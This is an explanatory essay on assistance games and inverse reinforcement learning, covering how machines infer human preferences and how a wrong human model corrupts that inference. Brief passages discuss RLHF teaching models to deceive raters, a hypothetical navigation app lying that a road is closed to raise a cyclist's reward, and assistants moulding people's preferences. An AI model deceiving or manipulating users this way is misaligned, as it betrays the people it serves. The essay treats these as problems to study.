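# Assistance games and the problem of a wrong human model

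## Reward functions, inferred preferences and models of human behaviour

A do-what-I-mean objective tells a machine to do what its designers or users intend rather than what they literally specified. Warren Teitelman coined the phrase in the 1960s for a software package that automatically corrected programmers' errors. Later computers kept a command called DWIM, which Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* treats as a small version of the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. Critics of the original package complained that it suited only the typing mistakes Teitelman himself tended to make. The program's model of how a person's intentions turn into keystrokes was a model of Teitelman alone.

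A more general machine meets the same difficulty. To obey the instruction "do what I mean", it needs a procedure for working out what a person means, including how to weigh what they say against what they do, and their first thoughts against later ones. Somebody has to write that procedure, or choose the data and method that produce it, and they can get it wrong just as they could have got the original instruction wrong. Telling the machine to interpret "mean" as its designers meant it doesn't solve the problem, because the machine must interpret that instruction too. A very capable machine might well work out what its designers intended, but it would act on that knowledge only if its existing goal already gave their intentions the right role. The assistance game, a formal model in which a machine pursues a person's goals while learning them from what the person does, is one attempt to solve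 this problem. Its critics reply that it still relies on a definition of "mean", in the form of an assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences.

People disagree about how much this regress matters in practice. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how much they understand of what users want. A system at the bottom, told to cure cancer, may propose a plan that kills the patient, and its users have to veto every such side effect themselves. *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* argues that doing what users mean is a self-correcting goal, because a smarter system will read intent better and more often notice when it ought to ask. That seems right, but it assumes the system's first reading of intent is good enough for it to recognise its own doubt and treat the user's answer as a correction.

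### Rewards, policies and regret

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for results the person likes more. A policy gives an action for each situation, or probabilities over several actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) places both in the usual setting, a Markov decision process, which also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

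Suppose a woman can cycle to work by the main road, which takes 20 minutes, or by the river path, which takes 25. Every five minutes of riding lowers her reward by one unit, and the quiet of the river path adds θ units. Her reward is then −4 for the main road and −5 + θ for the river path, so the river path is better by 1 if θ is 2 and worse by 1 if θ is 0. The reward parameter θ is the hidden quantity that determines what a person wants, and Θ is the set of values of θ that an observer considers possible. An example of a policy is to take the river path when it is dry and the main road when it rains.

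Because actions have later consequences, the standard aim is to maximise the discounted return. This is the sum of all future rewards, with each further step shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an endless run of river rides at −3 a day has a return of −30, and the main road at −4 a day has a return of −40.

Regret is the value lost by acting on an inferred reward function instead of the true one. If a navigation app infers that the cyclist cares only about time, and sends her down the main road every day when her true θ is 2, the regret is 10. An estimate of 1.5 is also wrong, but the app still sends her along the river path, so the regret is zero. An error about what someone wants causes no regret unless it changes a decision, which is why Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use regret as the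 main measure of how well their simulated robot has learned.

### Updating on evidence

The app cannot see θ. It can hold a probability for each possible value and revise those probabilities as the rides come in. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, finds that last name confusing, with some reason, since people speak of the likelihood "of the hypothesis" when the number is a probability of the evidence. The rule that connects them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents as a requirement of rationality, takes this form here:

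P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the app starts with even odds between θ = 0 and θ = 2, and assumes the cyclist takes whichever route is better for her 88% of the time. She takes the river path. That ride has a probability of 0.88 if θ is 2 and 0.12 if θ is 0, so the posterior for θ = 2 is 0.88. A second river ride raises it to about 0.98.

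Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with a continuous θ. A person and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. It starts with a uniform belief over θ. After it sees her make two staples, its belief is uniform from 0 to ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot will get no more evidence, it does best to act as though θ equals that mean. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples.

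The mean of ⅙ depends on the assumed rule as much as on the staples. A person who maximises only the value of her own two items makes two staples whenever θ is below ½. A robot that assumed this rule would infer from the same two staples that θ lies between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼.

### Why the inference needs a human model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy from a given reward function. The navigation app example has a real counterpart. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

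In Bayes' rule, the factor P(action | θ) is the human model, which gives the assumed probability of each action in a particular situation for a person who wants θ. Without it, the app can't learn anything about θ from a river ride. The app can't easily check this model because, as the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody observes a person's values directly. An app can predict every ride correctly and still be wrong about why the cyclist takes them.

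Skalse and Abate list the three models that most IRL algorithms use. The simplest is optimality, on which people always take the best action. Another, maximal causal entropy, has them trade reward against keeping their actions varied. The third is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × V(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′, θ))

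V(a, θ) is the value of action a to a person with reward parameter θ, the sum runs over all the actions open to her, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. With two options whose values differ by d, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). When β = 2 and d = 1, this is about 88%, the figure the app used for the cyclist. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-option form as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs.

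At β = 0 every action is equally probable whatever the person wants, so the posterior equals the prior. At β = 10 she takes the better route on 99.995% of rides, and a single ride shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000. As β grows without limit, the probability of a mistake falls to zero, so neither hypothesis can account for a cyclist who takes the river path on Monday and the main road on Tuesday. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that regret was lowest when the robot expected an intermediate level of reliability. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected near-perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same path is best.

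Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions, as Rawat and Rust show. In the economists' version, the person always does what is best for her, but the observer cannot see everything that bears on the choice (a headwind, say, or a parcel to post) and treats the unseen part as a random draw. If the draws follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann's, and β is the inverse of the draws' scale. The formula therefore doesn't show whether the cyclist's occasional main-road day is a slip or a sensible response to the wind, a distinction an app would need in order to help her.

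Either way, the randomness averages out over many choices, but systematic bias does not. For any β above zero, the formula predicts that people will choose the better of two options more than half the time, so a system that relies on it has to infer that the option people consistently choose more often is better. Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and mostly judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to be more probable than "bank teller". This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They propose lowering β for comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased. This gives the suspect answers less weight, but it cannot make the system treat them as evidence for the other option.

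### Three kinds of misspecification

An assumed model, prior or set of hypotheses is misspecified when it does not contain the truth. For the human model, Skalse and Abate compare the map f that the algorithm assumes from a person's reward function to the data with the real map g, and call f misspecified whenever the two differ. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour with no misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains. The prior over θ and the set Θ can also be wrong, and the effect of more data depends on which of the three is wrong.

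Suppose the app has a wrong model of the cyclist. The main road was shut for repairs and has since reopened, but she has not heard. She will take the river path whatever her θ is, so an observer with a correct model of her would learn nothing about θ from her choice. The app assumes that she knows both routes are open, so after one ride it is 88% confident that she values quiet, after two 98%, and after five 99.995%. More data makes the inference worse, because the app grows more confident even though the rides contain no information about θ. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because their flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper and larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. The robot could have detected its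 mistake if she had done something its model ruled out, but its model allows for this purchase.

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model that treats human errors as random noise can still infer the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One IRL model assumes that she is rational apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes the task, the estimate returns roughly to its starting point, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning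 Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, a film viewer who is still finding out what she likes. IRL normally assumes that people already act close to optimally, so it would treat the films she tries as evidence of settled tastes.

A wrong prior does less lasting harm, provided that it gives the truth some probability. If the app had started with only a 10% chance that the cyclist values quiet, and she does, three river rides would raise it to 45%, then 86%, then 98%. But recovering from the wrong prior takes data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks its user to choose between pairs of movements. In one example, the user shows the robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot treats this carelessness as a preference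 when it starts asking questions, so the first answers go towards correcting the error. In simulation, discarding what the robot had inferred about such neglected features, and about features irrelevant to the task, beat the usual method by up to 30.8% when questions were few. The bad prior came from a wrong human model, which assumed that the user was attending to everything at once.

If Θ omits the truth, the truth has a prior probability of zero, and updating on evidence cannot raise it. Perhaps the cyclist goes by the river because there is a bakery on the way. An app that considers only time and quiet will conclude that the cyclist likes quiet. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a physical example. A person pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance, but the robot cannot represent distance from people, so it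 changes its objective in a way she did not intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because the robot works out which of its hypotheses is right without checking whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot measure how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and learn less when the fit is poor. That should catch a push that no hypothesis explains, but it would miss the app's mistake, because the rides fit a love of quiet very well as long as the bakery stays by the river.

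## The case for assistance games: the human's objective becomes the machine's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives a machine an estimate of what somebody wants but doesn't specify what the machine should do with it. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes one naive plan from the 2010s: run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI system to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, saw two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and then follow it.

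One problem is that the robot would adopt desires that make sense only for a human. If it infers from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, and adopts that reward function, it will want coffee too. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink a coffee. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person washes. The mistake happens because the reward is for "I have coffee", and "I" means the robot once the robot adopts it. Naming the person, as in "Alice has coffee", keeps the meaning the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward.

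The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. The owner of a new household robot would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups of coffee under supervision. Standard IRL does not allow for any of this, or for talking about goals. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that under IRL a person can use language only to show the system how she would like it to talk.

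### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant (the "robot" in most of the papers), who share one reward function that only the human knows. It was originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The table gives the formal definition and illustrates each element with the office-supply example.

| Element | Meaning | In the office-supply game |
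|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two staples, two paperclips or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The assistant's actions | Make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the stock; only the human's action counts in round one, and only the assistant's in round two |
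| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The shared reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know | No supplies, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1 in the sums below |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, and then see each other's action. The reward measures how well both players are doing, but the assistant never sees the reward's value, which could reveal θ.

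A solution is a pair of policies. The human's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the assistant's can depend only on the history. The best pair has the highest expected discounted return, averaged over P₀. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although teaching and learning are not part of the definition.

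In 2014 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a precursor to this idea, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant helps a person towards a goal that it cannot observe. Their model treats the person as part of the environment. CIRL makes the person a player who can choose actions with the assistant in mind. Without that change, the model could not represent teaching.

Assistance games resemble the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with interests of their own. The assistant in an assistance game has no such interests. If designers could write down the correct θ, they could program it in and would not need an assistance game.

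### A fixed goal and a changing estimate

The assistant's goal throughout the game is to maximise R for this particular person's θ. As evidence comes in, the assistant's probabilities for the possible values of θ change, and so does the action that looks best. Similarly, an accountant who has to pay whatever a client owes has the same task before and after opening the client's files, though the amount the accountant would pay may change.

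This makes the game a formal version of a do-what-I-mean objective. Designers can write the goal in terms of θ, a fact about the person, without knowing its value. Instructions then serve as evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. An assistant that heard "clean up the dirt" would consider which values of θ might lead an owner to say that. Far more owners want a clean floor than want the same dirt collected repeatedly, so dumping it would score badly.

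An assistant also gains nothing by steering its estimate of the reward function towards something easy to satisfy, because its estimate has no effect on θ. That would work for a machine whose goal was to score well by its own current estimate.

### What the assistant has to remember

Finding the best pair of policies looks extremely hard, because when cooperating players each hold private information, each may need to track what the others know and what they believe about everyone else. This problem is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and algorithms that solve it in general take doubly exponential time.

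An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing the human knows and the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner, the coordinator, can stand in for both players. The coordinator sees only what both players can see. At each step it picks an action for the assistant and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "two staples if θ is below ½, otherwise two paperclips". The human, who knows θ, applies the rule. The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The state consists of the world state and θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possible states when both sets are finite. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same return.

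In any POMDP, the planner can act optimally using only its current belief about the hidden state. Every assistance game therefore has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ. For example, a navigation app that assigns 98% probability to its user valuing a quiet route does not need to store the rides that led to that estimate.

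The human can also use that belief. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, both players know the prior, so either can compute what the assistant believes after any sequence of actions under a given human policy. How far one action shifts the belief depends on the whole policy, including what the human would have done if θ had been different.

The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator must choose among a very large number of rules. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a cooking game in which each player can prepare one of three ingredients or wait, and the human wants one of two recipes. The human has 4² = 16 possible rules and the assistant has 4 actions, which makes 64 combinations at each step. With six recipes there would be 16,384. The dissertation describes a modified method that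 avoids this growth by computing the human's best action directly for each θ, so that the planner searches only over the assistant's actions. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the unmodified method ran out of memory, while the modified one still took less than half a second. These games are very small, however, and exact planning still takes a lot of computation.

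### Paperclips and staples

The office-supply game shows how a shared reward changes what the human does. Suppose the human ignores the assistant and maximises the value of her own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this policy demonstration by expert. She makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly ½, all three options are worth the same, and she makes one of each. An assistant that knows this policy does best to make 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 of each after one of each.

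Now let θ be 0.49. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the assistant makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the assistant's, so a human who understands the assistant will not behave like the expert in its model.

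To find where she should switch, add the two rounds together. Her options lead to 92 staples, 51 of each item or 92 paperclips, with total values of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. Two staples and one of each are equally good when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

In the same way, 92θ = 51 gives an upper threshold of 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best policy is to make one of each when θ is between the two thresholds, which is true for about 11% of its possible values. Under the expert policy, she made one of each only when θ was exactly ½.

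The assistant has no reason to change its responses. After seeing two staples, it now believes θ lies between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best choice. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that a human's best response to an IRL system can violate the assumption the system makes about her. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward. In this game, teaching helps only slightly. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 under the expert policy to about 69.3, because the two policies differ only when θ is close to ½. Teaching made a much larger difference in the group's simulated navigation task.

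### Russell's three principles

Russell has made the broader case for designing AI systems this way. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes a replacement built on three principles, which he restates in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
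2. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

Under the first principle, the machine has no purposes of its own. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasts this principle with Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence. He considers that law unnecessary because a machine that serves people's preferences already has a reason to keep itself working when they need it.

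The uncertainty about the objective required by the second principle makes a practical difference when the machine can get more evidence. Russell accepts that if nothing can reduce the uncertainty, the machine can simply average over the possible objectives and maximise the result. The cycling example shows why this fails when the machine can learn more. The main road is worth −4 to the cyclist and the river path −5 + θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The river path is therefore also worth −4 on average, and an app that uses only the average has no reason to prefer either route. An app that can ask her first will choose the main road if θ is 0 and the river path if it is 2, for an average of −3.5. Asking is therefore worth half a unit of reward, or two and a half minutes of her time, which an app that averaged θ before asking would miss. The same uncertainty can give an assistant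 a reason to let a human switch it off.

The third principle covers much more than demonstrations. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as evidence of what people want. He treats the standard model as a special case of the new one, suitable when people can specify the objective completely and correctly. They may be able to do so for a board game, but this is much less likely in medicine, where the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors and taxpayers all matter and the machine starts with no information about them.

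### Learning and acting in one plan

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue against building a system in two parts, one that learns what people want and one that acts on the result. Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. It plans to ask a question later and choose its next actions based on the answer. A two-part system cannot form this plan, because one part must finish learning what Alice wants before the other starts to act. It must either guess the filling or wait until Alice gets back to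 make the crust.

Combining the parts also helps a robot decide what to ask. Shah imagines a household robot that asks its owner when they like to eat, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if Martians landed. Each answer would tell the robot something about θ. But to recognise that the last question wastes the owner's time, the robot has to consider what it is likely to do, and in a two-part system only the part that acts has that information. An assistant combines the two parts, so it can put off the question until a landing seems likely.

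An assistant can also learn and help during the same task. If it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. With IRL, the machine usually watches a complete demonstration and helps the next time. Alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting does not solve the problem, because the machine cannot plan either phase around the other. Shah and colleagues also show that if all the communication comes first and all the action afterwards, assistance is equivalent to reward learning. The advantage therefore depends on whether learning and acting can overlap, as they do in most everyday help.

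A designer could patch a two-part system case by case, for example by adding a rule to begin any step that all the possible goals share. Assistance is attractive because nobody has to think of the rule in advance. However, Shah said that the paper compares mathematically optimal agents and sets aside how to build them. An optimal assistant would have to keep a probability for every reward function that Alice might have and update them all as it watched her, which is computationally intractable for a large set. Practical assistants have to approximate, and the comparison does not show how many of the benefits remain when they do.

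### Rewarding preferences instead of feedback

Today's language models learn to be helpful mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AssistanceZero*, which presents an assistant for building houses in the game Minecraft, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF goes wrong by rewarding whatever people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so a model may learn to deceive them. An assistance game removes that incentive because the reward depends on the true θ.

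They suggest that, for a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. One program might pass every test, while another fails in a rare case but comes with a more confident explanation. If the rater does not check the rare case and prefers the second program, RLHF pushes the model towards confident explanations. In an assistance game, the failed test lowers the reward whether or not anyone notices it.

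Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF usually scores one response at a time, which discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. They make a related criticism of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, which cannot ask what an ambiguous task means. It also predicts what the user would write next, whereas a good assistant complements the user's work.

The claim about deception is sound within the game but narrower than it first appears. Nobody can observe a real user's θ, so designers can give the true reward only in training, with simulated people whose θ they have chosen. In the Minecraft work, θ is the plan of a house, and the assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each incorrect one. With a real user, the assistant has to rely on what it learned about how simulated people behave. A shared reward removes the incentive to deceive people for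 their approval, but other reasons to deceive them may remain. If a cyclist persistently underrates the river path, an app could increase her true reward by telling her that the main road is closed. The reward favors honesty only if θ covers honesty or if the lie would harm her later.

Assistance and learning from human feedback are also less sharply opposed than they may seem. Shah distinguishes how people train a system from what the trained system does. Shah thinks learning from human feedback could produce a system that behaves like an assistant, keeps track of its uncertainty and asks questions when they matter.

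### What the formalism takes as given

The game assumes that the human has a reward function for the assistant to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no single scale ranks every outcome and there is no true θ. An assistant whose prior covers only reward functions could never discover that the person lacks one, because it would fit a reward function to whatever they did.

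The basic game also assumes that θ belongs to one person, that she knows it and that it never changes. A film viewer who is still finding out what she likes doesn't fully know her θ. Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems, and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. If preferences can change, the assistant could gradually mould people into wanting things that are easier to provide, which is a version of the shortcut that a fixed θ ruled out.

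Researchers have extended the framework to several people, and to people who do not know their own preferences. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest case of an assistance game and said the real situation has many people, shifting rewards and a lot of missing information. He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He did not think building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to such games would do much by itself to reduce existential risk, because those systems' methods for tracking uncertainty were too weak.

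Another assumption is that the players have settled on compatible policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes a game with two types of human, who differ only in whether they like or dislike lava. The human first demonstrates a route in a place where her attitude to lava makes no difference, and the assistant must later choose between an area with lava and one without. If two routes are equally good, the players can use them as a code, with one route meaning that she likes lava and the other that she doesn't. The opposite code works equally well. If the human uses one code and the assistant the other, the assistant makes the wrong choice every time, even though each player's policy is part of an optimal solution.

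Repeated play partly avoids this problem. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn to work together over many rounds, with the assistant observing only the human's actions. Their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The scheme includes an algorithm for the human to follow, so a person who behaves differently may do worse.

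The assistant also needs to know the human's policy, which serves as its human model. In the mathematics, the coordinator chooses both policies, so the assistant already has this model. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a policy. For a real person, the designers have to supply P(action | θ) themselves or find a way for the assistant to learn it.

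## The case against: designers must still specify how behaviour reveals preferences

Critics of assistance games build their objection on the designers' need to supply P(action | θ). It runs in steps:

1. The assistant learns about θ only through the human model, P(action | θ).
2. Designers supply the human model, either directly or by choosing the data and method that produce it.
3. If the human model is wrong, more data can make the assistant more confident in a wrong θ, namely whichever value fits the behaviour best under that model.
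4. An assistant that is unsure which human model is right needs a prior over human models, and designers have to supply that too.
5. Designers who could not write down what a person wants must therefore write down how her behaviour reveals it, and a mistake there can do as much damage as a mistake in the objective.

The first step follows from the definition of the game, and it applies to speech as well as actions. The assistant can learn from "Please stop" only if it has a probability, for each θ, that a person with that θ would say it.

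The second describes ordinary practice, since methods for learning from human feedback usually fix β at a single value, as Horter and colleagues note. Such choices determine how much an observer can infer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can identify her preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more about her preferences. If it assumes that she learns in a Boltzmann-rational way, it can bound the error in its estimate of her whole reward function. This stronger result depends on an assumption that doesn't fit people well, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need exact estimates of every option's value.

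The third step rests on a theorem proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. When the truth lies outside the model, the posterior gathers around the permitted hypotheses with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. The assistant's confidence is then a poor guide to its accuracy. A range that should contain the true value 95% of the time may contain it far less often, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

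A wrong human model does not always lead to a wrong estimate of θ. If a person prefers cake and takes it on 80% of days, an assistant that expects her to take it on 88% of days has misjudged her reliability but still knows that she prefers cake. The objection therefore depends on cases in which the best-fitting θ is wrong and the error is harmful.

### Cake on eight days out of ten

Suppose a person wants to eat fruit at lunch, but the canteen also sells cake, and over ten days she picks cake on eight. Her assistant considers two possibilities, that she wants cake and that she wants fruit, and starts with even odds. Its human model is Boltzmann with β = 2, and whichever food she wants is worth one unit more to her than the other. Each cake day multiplies the odds for cake by e², and each fruit day divides them by e²:

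e¹⁶ / e⁴ = e¹² ≈ 163,000

The assistant now puts the odds that she wants cake at 163,000 to 1. Ten more days like these would raise them to about 26 billion to 1. Its model predicts that someone who wants cake will choose it on 88% of days, and someone who wants fruit will choose cake on 12%. The observed rate of 80% matches neither prediction but is much closer to 88%. If the assistant acts on its conclusion and orders cake every day, she is worse off than she was without help, when she had fruit twice.

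Another assistant has a human model that allows for temptation. It assumes that people who want cake take it 95% of the time, and that people who want fruit give in and take cake 80% of the time. The same ten days now give these odds for cake:

(0.95 / 0.80)⁸ × (0.05 / 0.20)² ≈ 0.25

That is about 4 to 1 in favour of fruit. The two fruit days are strong evidence because someone who wanted cake would rarely pass it up twice in ten days.

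She could tell the first assistant, "I want fruit," but it also needs a human model to interpret that sentence. Suppose it treats speech as more reliable than lunch choices and uses a Boltzmann model with β = 5, so that she is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds fall to e⁷, still about 1,100 to 1 for cake. She would have to say it three times before the odds favoured fruit, and if her lunches didn't change, she would have to repeat it about every four days to stop the odds from moving back towards cake. Saying it once to the temptation assistant would bring the odds to about 600 to 1 for fruit.

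A designer could give people's statements more weight relative to their behaviour. That would be sensible when someone says she wants to keep to a diet, but a mistake when she politely says she would love to come to a dull party. The right weight depends on when people mean what they say, which a do-what-I-mean objective was supposed to determine.

The assistant could also keep both human models and let the evidence decide between them. Its conclusion then depends on how probable the designers made each model at the start:

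| Prior probability of the temptation model | Odds after the ten days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 to 1 for cake |
| 50% | About even |
| 90% | 3 to 1 for fruit |

More lunches would help in this case. A person who wants fruit and gives in 80% of the time fits the record better than a cake lover who takes cake 88% of the time, so after 100 such days an assistant that started at 50% would favour fruit by about 14 to 1. But the advantage disappears if the Boltzmann model has a β of 1.39 instead of 2, because a cake lover with that β also takes cake on exactly 80% of days. The assistant then can't distinguish her from the person who wants fruit and gives in, however many lunches it observes, and the odds between the two explanations stay at the designers' prior. An impossibility theorem extends this point to behaviour in general.

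### Doing better than the person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem, where an AI system has unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open, so he did not think that more data or faster computers would be enough.

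An assistant cannot improve on a person's choices just by predicting them more accurately, although in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. A perfectly accurate model of the canteen customer predicts cake on 80% of days, and an assistant that followed it would imitate her by serving cake just as often. To do better, the assistant has to treat some of her choices as mistakes, and the record of her lunches does not show which ones. Christiano concludes that "the error model isn't an afterthought", because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the AI should keep and which it should discard. This matters most for systems meant to outperform people, where people would also find mistakes hardest to catch.

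An assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake is normative. *The Specification Trap* connects the need for such an assumption to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. A person who ranks one option above another may be expressing an ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding of the options, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. On this view, an assistance game still does not derive what ought to be done from facts alone, because its designers make a normative judgement when they choose the model of the human.

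Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Because of what they know about addiction, most people would still say that a good assistant shouldn't keep offering him cigarettes.

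Bob's case also bears on a common reply. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* is a post that criticises assistance games for assuming that people know their own values. A commenter on it asks how an AI could work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself. Friends and doctors do this fairly often, though not reliably. They have some working model of human error, and the difficulty is giving a machine an adequate one.

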